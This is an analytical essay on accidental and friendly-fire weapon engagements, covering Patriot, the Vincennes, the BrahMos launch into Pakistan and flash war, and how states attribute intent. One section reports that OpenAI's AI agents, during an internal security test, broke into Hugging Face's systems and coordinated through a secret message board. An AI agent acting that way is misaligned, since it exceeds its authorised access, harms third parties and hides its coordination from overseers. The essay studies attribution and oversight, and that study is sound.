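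Electronic identification should have corrected this. In a system called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", a battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power. The cockpit might not have displayed this fault, so the airmen may have had no reason to follow the procedure for a failed IFF. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's computer.

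The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have shown them a friendly aircraft returning. The inquiry thought the missing equipment might also explain the missing codes. If so, the same delay deprived the crew of both the codes and the wider picture, which a planner would have counted as independent safeguards.

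The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds but doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. The inquiry's figure seems more reliable, because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The longer time also makes the accident look more avoidable, because the inquiry judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, whose flight path was changing, if the crew had delayed firing. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system.

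US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the British account, too, the crew launched the missile. So people decided to fire, and a rule requiring a human order for every attack would probably not have saved the Tornado.

Commanders reacted by putting the launchers on standby so that each target would get a second look before a battery could fire, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April a false track of a ballistic missile appeared, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, one launcher fired as soon as it was ready. When the interceptor switched on its own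 seeker, it found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby and destroyed it.

In Central Command's version, reported in a press account kept by the AI Incident Database, the battery instead mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and headquarters then wrongly marked its path as a missile track. The disagreement matters in practice because better identification of aircraft would do little about a track created by interference. In Hawley's version, the new precaution also contributed to the accident by turning an order to get ready into an order to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the officer had done what the Army had trained him to do.

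The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the whole campaign. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board also found that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that the links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were too weak to give a battery a shared picture of the sky.

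The Army already knew from tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the warning had not reached the crews' training. Officers had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley judged that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

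The Army later improved the software, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common in a 2006 test of software meant to correct the 2003 faults.

### USS Vincennes: a crew that misread good data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The cruiser's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly and recorded it climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code.

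But crew members in the ship's control room called out that the aircraft was descending towards them. One operator had linked it to a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The large screens did not display altitude, so senior officers relied heavily on what they heard. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the ship fired two missiles on the captain's authority.

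The Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong. On the Vincennes the computer was right, but the officers trusted colleagues who contradicted it. Training operators to doubt the computer would therefore have helped the Patriot crews but done harm on the Vincennes. Operators need a way to tell when to doubt it, such as a second source of data. According to Hawley, Patriot's human-factors specialists never mentioned the lessons of the Vincennes or several other well-known accidents in their documents.

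### What a supervisor needs

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out three requirements for a person supervising an autonomous system. The person must understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a working means of doing so, such as a communication link or a switch. The table applies these requirements to the people who were in a position to prevent each attack.

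| Case | Did they understand the situation? | Did they have time? | Could they have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuugiri, 1996 | No, nobody had confirmed the aircraft's position | Yes, before the order to fire | Yes, by withholding the order |
| Flight 1812, 2001 | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| South African gun, 2007 | Yes, once it began to swing | No, under a second | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | No, they took it for a missile | About a minute | Yes, by holding fire |
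| F/A-18, 2003 | No, the officer overlooked the automatic mode | Very little after his order | Yes, by leaving the launchers on standby |
| Vincennes, 1988 | No, they thought the airliner was attacking | A few minutes | Yes, by holding fire |

In four of the six cases, someone could have prevented the attack but misunderstood what was happening. Lohatla is the only case in which the people at the gun clearly lacked both the time and the means to intervene. A steel end-stop to limit the gun's rotation would have helped more there than a supervisor.

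This is a problem for a treaty that relies on human control. An inspector could confirm that a weapon has an operator's console and an off switch, but in most of these cases the crew already had something equivalent. It would be much harder to confirm that a tired operator will understand what is on the screen. The United States has required "positive human control" of its air-defence systems for decades. Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the term, and that officials treat the requirement as met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Some treaty proposals would exempt close-in defences altogether, including guns like the Yuugiri's.

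On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, where the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces. Janes and TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reported that the Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship's identification systems broke down on average 11 times a day, and the crew relied on displays that were less exact than they assumed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. The machine did not fire on its own initiative but, as in the Tornado case, the crew depended on a computer's picture of the sky without knowing how poor it was.

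### Small risks over many hours

An individual battery may go for decades without a mistaken attack, but a whole force accumulates hours quickly. Suppose that 1,000 automatic air-defence systems around the world stand watch all year, able to fire by themselves. A year has 8,760 hours, so together they accumulate 8.76 million system-hours. If false engagements happen independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one is:

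P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−rate × hours)

At one false engagement per 10 million system-hours, the expected number in a year is 0.876 and the chance of at least one is about 58%. The rate is an assumption, since no public record gives the true one. The table shows how the result changes with the rate. It also shows how many failure-free hours of testing engineers would need to be 95% confident that a system's rate is no higher than the one assumed.

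| False engagements per system-hour | Chance of at least one in a year | Test hours needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 99.98% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 58% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 8.4% | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.9% | 3 billion |

The same formula gives the test hours needed. The probability that a system completes a test without failing is e^(−failure rate × hours), which falls to 5% when the hours reach about three divided by the failure rate. For a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, 100 systems would have to run day and night for 34 years to reach that point.

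A realistic test programme is too short to reveal the problem reliably. Ten systems running for 30 days accumulate 7,200 hours. If their true rate were one false engagement per 10,000 hours, a thousand times worse than intended, they would still have a 49% chance of completing the test without one. An armed force that put 1,000 of these systems on permanent watch could expect 876 false engagements in the first year.

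The Iraq campaign shows that a rate of that order is possible in war. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot batteries over 30 days, or at most 43,200 system-hours. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. That is roughly one shootdown per 21,600 hours, more than 400 times the rate of one per 10 million hours. Two events are too few for a precise estimate, and the sky over Iraq was exceptionally crowded. The board preferred to count encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft. There were millions of these, so even a very unlikely failure had many chances to occur. By that measure, Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft less than once in a million encounters.

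Simulating difficult encounters is more efficient than waiting for them, but engineers can simulate only the ones they think of. A test designer in 2002 would have had to think of combining a silent transponder, a missing code, a battery without its communications equipment and a jet whose landing approach resembled a missile's flight. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents predicts that some such combination will always escape the designers. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will behave in a particular situation. A long test in quiet skies measures reliability but may reveal little about predictability.

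The formula also ignores the fact that systems of the same type share software and parts. A hidden flaw may cause no accidents for years and then several in a week, when conditions change for all the systems at once. For the same average number of errors, this makes both accident-free years and clusters of accidents more likely, and a rival could easily mistake a cluster for a deliberate campaign.

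Commanders can reduce the risk more easily than engineers can, by limiting the time systems spend in automatic mode. If the 1,000 systems are in that mode for only 1% of the time, they accumulate 87,600 armed hours in a year, and the chance of a false engagement falls from 58% to about 0.9%. But most of those hours would probably come in a crisis, when rival aircraft are flying close by and their governments are most likely to take a shootdown as an attack.

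### The case for automatic defences

Turning the automatic mode off can also lead to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and called the missile defence overall "a substantial success" despite the aircraft losses.

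A person could not have done this work unaided. Iraq's shorter-range Al Samoud missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), and a battery may detect it only partway through. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since permission would often have come too late, and that it was lucky that no more missiles came. Officers who give the order themselves can also destroy the wrong aircraft, as happened with the Vincennes and the Yuugiri.

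According to the MIT slides, failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, whereas shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, a crew who want to minimise deaths should fire whenever the chance that the track is a missile exceeds about 1%. There were some 4,500 friendly sorties for every missile over Iraq, so the radar evidence would have to favour a missile by about 45 to 1 to reach that threshold. This supports setting the system to fire fairly readily in a war against an enemy with chemical weapons, which the coalition believed Iraq had.

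In peacetime, an approaching aircraft is unlikely to be hostile, so firing should require much stronger evidence, as with the missile warnings. A mistake is also worse if the aircraft belongs to a rival, because it could start a war as well as kill those on board. A battery that keeps its wartime settings after the fighting ends will therefore fire too readily, even if its software works as intended.

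## Errors that crossed a border: the 2022 BrahMos launch and the AI agent intrusions of 2026

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It was almost certainly a BrahMos, a supersonic missile that India developed with Russia, and it crashed near the town of Mian Channu without hurting anyone. Except in the Vincennes case, the weapons in the previous section hit allies, bystanders or their own side. This missile landed in a nuclear-armed rival's territory, and the rival had to work out what had happened.

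A government in that position has to work out whose system acted, whether a fault, hacking, jamming or an order made it act, whether anyone meant it to happen, and whether it is over.

The answers depend on different evidence. Radar may show within minutes where a missile came from, but most of the evidence about the cause is in the other side's launcher and computers. Knowing who owns the missile does not show that its government meant to fire it, because a hacker or a disobedient officer can launch it. The most urgent question is whether the attack is over, because a state that expects a second missile has a reason to strike the launcher at once, whatever it believes caused the first.

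### Seven minutes of radar

Pakistan's air force detected the missile on radar at 18:43:43 local time near Sirsa, 104 kilometres inside India, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. The missile was flying southwest at 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound, and turned northwest after 70 to 80 kilometres. It crossed the border at 18:46:45, flew 124 kilometres over Pakistan and crashed at 18:50:29, after the air force had tracked it for 6 minutes and 46 seconds.

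Indian officials later said that the missile had taken off near Ambala, nearly 175 kilometres from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists finds this more likely, because India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. At its published speed, a BrahMos needs about three and a half minutes to cover that distance, so the flight probably lasted about ten minutes and Pakistan saw the last seven. A counterstrike on the place where the radar track began would have hit the wrong target.

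The published distance and flight time also imply a speed well below the one Pakistan announced. Covering 124 kilometres in 3 minutes and 44 seconds takes an average speed of about 2,000 kilometres per hour, or roughly 1.9 times the speed of sound at that height. The track may still be right, since a missile that was running out of fuel would slow down, but Indian defence sources said the map that Pakistan released was wrong.

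The two sides also disagreed about where the missile was supposed to go. Pakistani officers thought it had been heading for a firing range in the Indian state of Rajasthan before it turned. Indian sources told reporters that it had followed the path it would take in a war, and that "certain factors" had kept any target out of danger. The missile went astray if the Pakistani account is right, but if the Indian one is, its guidance worked and someone had loaded a route into Pakistan during an inspection.

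Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down, and its officers explained that their peacetime measures differ from wartime ones. Air traffic was another reason for caution. The missile flew at 40,000 feet, while airliners in the area were between 35,000 and 42,000 feet, an air force officer said at a briefing reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. An interceptor fired after a minute's thought could have brought down an airliner, as happened with Flight 1812.

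### Two days of silence

India and Pakistan have a hotline between senior army officers. India did not use it, according to Pakistani officials and unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). Bloomberg's sources said that Indian air force officers instead moved to shut down their missile systems to prevent further launches. If so, even India was not certain for a time that the incident was over, and Pakistan had far less information.

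Pakistan's air defence centre reportedly suspended all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases stayed on alert until the afternoon of 14 March. Bloomberg also reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India and held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong. That claim comes from anonymous sources, and Pakistan's army and foreign ministry did not immediately respond to questions about it.

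Pakistan's military announced the incident on 10 March, and India acknowledged it on 11 March. On 15 March the Indian defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the missile had launched at around 7 p.m. during routine maintenance and inspection. He said India "later learnt" that it had landed in Pakistan (Rediff, 2022).

In *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Christopher Clary considered possible reasons for India's delay in reporting the launch. India may have hoped that Pakistan would not notice the missile, or would not find debris that could reveal its technology. It may also have been unsure of the trajectory and assumed that the missile had stayed on the Indian side. The last is the best excuse but still a weak one, because officers can report a lost missile before they know where it landed.

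Pakistan's foreign ministry replied with a list of questions, which Dawn published. It asked about the missile's type and flight path, whether India kept missiles ready to launch even during maintenance, and why India had not told Pakistan immediately. It also asked whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. Pakistan's national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, called for an investigation into whether the launch was inadvertent "or something more intentional".

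The later court case strongly suggests that the launch was a blunder, and India had little to gain from firing on purpose. The Atlantic Council noted that some critics nevertheless argued India had done so to test Pakistan's air defences. Their theory is hard for outsiders to refute, because a state that wanted to test its neighbour's radars might well fire one unarmed missile and then apologise.

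The incident did not escalate, for several reasons. Pakistani officers judged the missile "certainly unarmed" and publicly attributed no motive to India. The two countries' recent ceasefire was holding, and both were preoccupied with other borders, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. Clary compares this with the crisis of February 2019, when the two air forces exchanged strikes, Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and India reportedly threatened to fire missiles unless Pakistan returned him safely. The same accident that week would have looked like India carrying out its threat.

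A Soviet missile landed in China in September 1986, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. The 2022 BrahMos launch was therefore probably not the first time one nuclear power had accidentally fired a missile onto another's territory, although Clary suggested it might be.

### What India's inquiry found

India's explanation changed several times. It first blamed "a technical malfunction". Singh left that phrase out of his address to parliament, and serving officers told The Wire that the omission was a clue to what had gone wrong. The next day a large Indian newspaper blamed a simulation exercise. On 23 August the air force announced that a court of inquiry had found three officers at fault for departing from standard procedures, as Kadidal (2022) reported for Janes. The government dismissed all three.

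One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court, and the case revealed details that India had not given Pakistan. According to the air force's reply, as reported by The Economic Times, a launcher carrying several missiles was due to travel by road as part of an inspection. The "combat connectors", which link the missiles to a junction box, should have been detached before the convoy moved, but they stayed attached. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports the air force's submission that the launcher's commander then committed an "unsafe act" by launching a missile, and that the crew knew about the connectors but failed to stop him. The inquiry had examined 16 witnesses.

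Sharma, the unit's engineering officer, alleged that an air commodore and a squadron leader had overridden on-screen safety messages and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. In a later filing, he said the procedures did not make clear who had to detach the connectors. He also said the commanding officer had changed the mission from one missile to three without telling him. The air force called his allegations against the air commodore baseless and said Sharma had been inside the launcher, where he could have prevented the launch.

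The Delhi High Court refused to suspend Abhinav Sharma's dismissal while his case went on (*Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors*, 2023). At that hearing, the government's lawyer said the BrahMos misfire "could have led to a situation of war" (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*).

India had a commercial reason to blame human error rather than a malfunction. Six weeks before the accident, it had signed a contract worth about $375 million to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines. Blaming the equipment would have helped Sharma, yet the allegations reported in the press concern people and procedures. This makes human error the more credible explanation, but it does not show whether the crew or the people who wrote their instructions were mainly at fault.

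Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the inquiry's findings the day after India announced them and repeated its demand for a joint investigation (*Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident*, 2022). The demand was partly diplomatic, but there was also a practical case for it, because neither country could check the other's evidence. Pakistan had the wreckage and radar recordings, while India had the launcher, its data and the crew.

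The BrahMos was not an autonomous weapon. Its truck is called a "Mobile Autonomous Launcher", but "autonomous" here means that the vehicle can operate on its own away from a base. People in the launcher fired the missile, and the missile did not choose its target. A treaty requiring a person to order every attack would therefore not have prevented the launch.

### Why the missile-test agreement did not apply

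India and Pakistan signed an agreement in Islamabad on 3 October 2005 to warn each other about missile tests. The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each state to give at least three days' notice of a five-day period in which it plans a test. Each state must also keep the missile's path at least 40 kilometres from the border and the planned impact area at least 75 kilometres away.

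This agreement does not cover the accidental BrahMos launch. It applies only to flight tests that a state "intends to undertake", and only to ballistic missiles, whose engines burn for a short time before the missile coasts along an arc. The BrahMos is a cruise missile, whose engine runs throughout the flight. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, nevertheless wrote that India took 48 hours to confirm the misfire "despite" the agreement.

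Pakistan proposed in 2005 to include cruise missiles in the agreement on announcing missile tests, and India declined, according to CASS, a Pakistani think tank. Clary supports adding them now but doubts that it would have prevented this accident. He is surely right, since India could not have given three days' notice of a launch it did not intend. A wider agreement might even have made the launch look worse. If India had been required to announce every cruise-missile test, Pakistan could have ruled out an ordinary test as soon as it saw an unannounced missile.

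An older agreement, from 1991, fits better. It requires the two states to investigate any inadvertent airspace violation promptly and tell the other air force's headquarters the results "without delay", according to the text in PA-X, a database of peace agreements. Clary argues that India's two-day silence appears to contradict this. India could answer that the preamble is about aircraft flying near the border, or that it owed Pakistan only the results of its investigation, which did not exist on the first evening. A duty to telephone within a set number of minutes would leave less room for argument.

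### If learned software had fired the missile

If the launcher had instead been autonomous, with a classifier trained to recognise incoming missiles and permission to fire back by itself, it could have mistaken a harmless radar return for an attack and launched. Pakistan's radar would have shown the same track, so identifying the missile's owner would have been no harder, but the other three questions would have been harder to answer.

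India's investigators could inspect a connector and ask 16 people what they had done. When a classifier makes a mistake, there may be no broken part to inspect, and no witness can say what it responded to. Investigators would need the exact software version, the sensor data it received and its settings at that moment. Rerunning the software with these might confirm that it fires, but they would still have to find out which feature of the signal set it off and which other signals would have the same effect.

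Intent would also be harder to judge if the launcher were autonomous. A log with no launch command would support India's claim that nobody gave the order, but Pakistan would have to trust that nobody had edited the log. Even with a genuine log, Pakistan could reasonably hold India responsible for a shot it had not ordered if India had loosened the launcher's firing rules during a dispute, knowing that this made a mistake more likely.

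The greatest difference is whether the incident is over. After a crew's blunder, commanders can detach the connectors and remove the crew. If the flaw is in shared software, the only safe course is to take every launcher running the same version out of automatic mode until engineers understand the flaw. India would have to do this while Pakistan's bases were on high alert, and Pakistan could not easily verify that India had done it.

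### Drones over Poland

Jamming can send a weapon off course without any fault in the weapon or any order to cross a border. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Belarus said jamming had caused drones to lose their way. President Donald Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said it was not.

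It was fairly clear within hours who owned the drones, but the argument over intent continued. The number of drones is evidence against an accident, though jamming over a wide area could affect many drones at once. Investigators could identify the type of drone from the wreckage and perhaps recover its programmed route, but they could not tell from it whether someone in Moscow had chosen a route close to the border in the hope that a few drones would stray across.

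### The Hugging Face intrusion

The reverse happened in a civilian computing case, where the victim could tell what kind of attacker it faced but not whose it was. In July 2026 AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and were part of an internal cybersecurity test. They were not weapons and no state was involved, but the case is relevant because of how long both companies took to work out what had happened.

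The intrusion began on the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", though it did not know whose agent it was. It had also reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

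*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists what OpenAI did next. On 16 July it contacted Hugging Face to ask about the effects of the breach, evidently without suspecting its own agents. On 19 July it discovered an attack on part of its own network and began to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were one. It said so publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

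Nine days passed before OpenAI knew that its own system was responsible, even though it had the computers, the agents and the records. Its later technical report states that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This suggests that OpenAI could have noticed much sooner if it had applied those safeguards to the test.

The public account kept changing after OpenAI came forward, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 27 July Hugging Face published a detailed timeline and new findings about customers' content, and it later corrected the stated length of the intrusion and its description of the data involved. On 30 July it corrected what it had said about outsiders. The maintainers of a project called ExploitGym had taken no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up some of the outside software and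 labelled it with the name of another project, CyberGym. Investigators who took names in the records at face value could have blamed the wrong people.

The table compares how long each injured party waited for answers.

| Question | BrahMos, from 9 March 2022 | Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose system acted? | Minutes from radar, 2 days for India's admission | 9 to 10 days |
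| What caused it? | 167 days for India's finding, which Pakistan rejected | 46 days for OpenAI's technical report |
| Did anyone mean it? | India denied it after 2 days, and Pakistan wanted proof | Hugging Face's chief executive ruled out malice after 10 days |
| Is it over? | Pakistani bases stayed on alert for nearly 5 days | Hugging Face ended the intrusion 2 days after detecting it |

A missile's track leads back to a country, but a software intrusion can pass through the computers of people who know nothing about it, so the victim may see only the last machine in the chain. If armed forces use similar agents in their own networks, an agent could break into a rival's network before the agent's own country knew about it. That country might honestly deny the intrusion in the first week, and when the denial turned out to be false, the rival might disbelieve every later statement.

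### Why software errors are hard to trace

Records are often missing. A weapon might record its decision to fire but discard the raw sensor data behind it, because radars and cameras produce far more data than a small computer can store. Without those data, investigators cannot tell whether the error came from the software or from the data it received. If the computer was aboard a missile or drone, the impact may also have destroyed it, and the other side has whatever survived.

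Many errors are hard to reproduce. NORAD could not reproduce its failure of 1979 or make the suspect chip of 1980 fail again, although its computers were supposed to give the same answer every time. Many modern AI agents choose each step partly at random, so the same agent with the same instructions may behave differently on the next run. If a harmful action occurs once in 10,000 runs under identical conditions, engineers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Conditions in a crowded strait or on the open internet never repeat exactly.

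The behaviour of agents that work together is even harder to re-create. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. Their analysis describes how the agents collaborated through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). What one agent did may have depended on messages from the others, so an engineer who reran it alone might see nothing unusual. The investigators could describe the collaboration only because a record of it survived.

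Making a faulty system safe also changes the evidence, because it alters the state in which the system failed. Hugging Face was still right to cancel the stolen credentials, and India's officers were right to shut down their missile systems. Engineers can copy the software and memory first, but the system may remain dangerous while they do. A system that keeps learning changes even without repairs, so the version that investigators test a week later may no longer make the mistake.

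Finally, the people with the best evidence may want to mislead. A government that attacks on purpose and regrets it can blame a software error, and outsiders will find this hard to disprove when they cannot inspect the software or reproduce what it did. A government that wanted to probe a rival's defences at little risk could use the same excuse. The injured side may call an accident deliberate to win sympathy abroad, or accept a doubtful excuse to avoid having to retaliate.

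### What disclosure and shared logs can settle

Still, the Hugging Face case ended without a feud, in large part because the companies were open about what had happened. They identified the agents' owner within a day of comparing details of the stolen credentials. On 21 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the events, and on 26 August it published 37 pages of findings, while METR and Redwood published 91. India might have satisfied Pakistan in the same way if it had telephoned on the first evening and let Pakistani experts examine the launcher's data.

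States would find it harder to share records than Hugging Face and OpenAI did. The two companies had reason to cooperate and could share records without weakening anyone's defences. A launcher's data could reveal its targets, routes and the conditions under which it fires, and Pakistan's radar recordings could show India where the coverage is poor. Even OpenAI limited what outsiders examined. According to Fortune, it asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their review did not cover the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents.

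How much a piece of evidence should reassure a rival depends on how easily a deliberate attacker could produce it. Bayes' rule gives the result most simply in terms of odds:

odds of an accident after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if it was an accident ÷ chance if it was deliberate)

The following example uses invented figures and treats three kinds of evidence as independent. Suppose that when a missile lands, the government of the country it hit thinks an accident 90% likely in a calm year but only 10% likely in a crisis. It then finds that there was only one missile, which was unarmed and hit nothing important. This would be true of 80% of accidents and 10% of deliberate launches. The other government would telephone promptly after 80% of accidents, and after 40% of deliberate launches in order to deceive. Experts would find the logs genuine and consistent with an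 accident in 80% of real accidents, but in only 4% of faked ones.

| What the injured government knows | Chance of an accident, calm year | Chance of an accident, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A missile has landed | 90% | 10% |
| It was alone, unarmed and hit nothing important | 99% | 47% |
| The same, and the other side stays silent | 96% | 23% |
| The same, and the other side telephones promptly | 99% | 64% |
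| The same, with a prompt call and logs that experts accept | 99.97% | 97% |

In a calm year, the circumstances alone are almost enough to show that an incident was an accident, which fits Pakistan's restraint in 2022 despite India's silence. In a crisis, a prompt call raises the probability that the incident was an accident from 47% to 64%, while silence lowers it to 23%. Only the logs make an accident nearly certain, because they are the hardest evidence to fake. A tamper-resistant recorder could make them even harder to fake.

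But logs take time to examine. OpenAI had its own agents' records and outside help, and its report still came out 46 days after the intrusion. On the first evening of a crisis, a government would have, at best, the circumstances of the attack and a telephone call to go on. On these figures, it would put the chance that the attack was deliberate at about one in three.

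## Two automated forces facing each other

When the BrahMos landed in Pakistan, people decided whether to fire back. Altmann and Sauer argue that if software made that decision on both sides, the two automated forces could turn a crisis into a war before anyone understood what had caused the first shot. They offer this argument as a reason for a ban. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons.

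### Four premises

A remotely operated drone has to send its pictures to an operator and wait for a command, which can add a few seconds for transmission and much longer for the operator to decide. An opponent whose weapons skip this exchange can fire first. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for tasks that require faster reactions than a human's. But he conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

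The evidence for this premise is strong for missile defence, since the Phalanx and Patriot have automatic modes for this reason. It is weaker for attack drones, because their designers have another motive for autonomy, which is that a drone that needs no radio link is hard to jam. Speed can also be a reason to keep people involved. Altmann and Sauer cite a warning by Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, that autonomous weapons could destroy their own side's forces faster than anyone could intervene.

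The argument also assumes that the two forces are close together during a crisis. Each side's drones would be within reach of the other's, and a commander who waited for certainty might lose his drones before they had fired. This is plausible, because crewed ships and aircraft already meet at close range in disputed waters, but for swarms it is still a forecast. The example in the 2017 article is an American demonstration of 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones, which faced no opponent. Governments can also choose to keep their forces apart.

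Software guarding such a swarm would have a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and some of those signs would be false. Altmann and Sauer mention sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, and a malfunction. Of the argument's premises, the one about false signs has the best evidence. Glare probably caused the Soviet alarm of 1983, and in 2003, according to Hawley, a false missile track led a Patriot launcher in automatic mode to fire. At close range, a swarm's operators would have almost no time to check whether a sign was real.

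The last premise is that nobody can test beforehand how the two forces will interact. Altmann and Sauer attribute this to "the nature of military conflict" and to the number of possible outcomes. A more specific reason follows from their later point about arms control, that no state would let others inspect the software that runs its weapons. If better algorithms decide who wins a battle between swarms, as Scharre has suggested, each side has a strong reason to keep its algorithms secret.

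Their civilian example is from April 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules by watching the prices change. One program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.27 times its rival's price, perhaps because the seller did not own the book and would have to buy a copy. Together they raised the price by about 27% in each round. Either rule would have been harmless against a fixed price, and anyone who knew both could have predicted the spiral with simple arithmetic. Eventually one of the sellers noticed and intervened.

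Military interactions can be tested to some extent. An armed force can simulate many kinds of opponent and watch how a rival's drones behave in exercises. It can also set firm limits on its own weapons that hold whatever the rival does. But it cannot show that the simulated opponent behaves like the real one, which may have received new software the night before.

Altmann and Sauer also see a motive for attacking on purpose. A swarm risks no crew, costs relatively little and can attack from many directions at once, so whoever strikes first may gain a large advantage. Swarms could also threaten antennas, sensors and vehicles that nuclear forces depend on. An attacker might doubt that it could disarm its rival this way, but the possibility would still worry the rival. A worried government will set its software to react to weaker signs of attack, which makes an accidental exchange more likely.

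### "Flash war" and the crash of 2010

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, calls such an exchange a "flash war". In his book *Army of None* (2018), he compares it to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and send prices plunging within minutes. His version requires only that fast systems respond to each other in ways their designers did not foresee, even without swarms or a government that wants to strike first. He applies the idea to cyber operations as well as to weapons.

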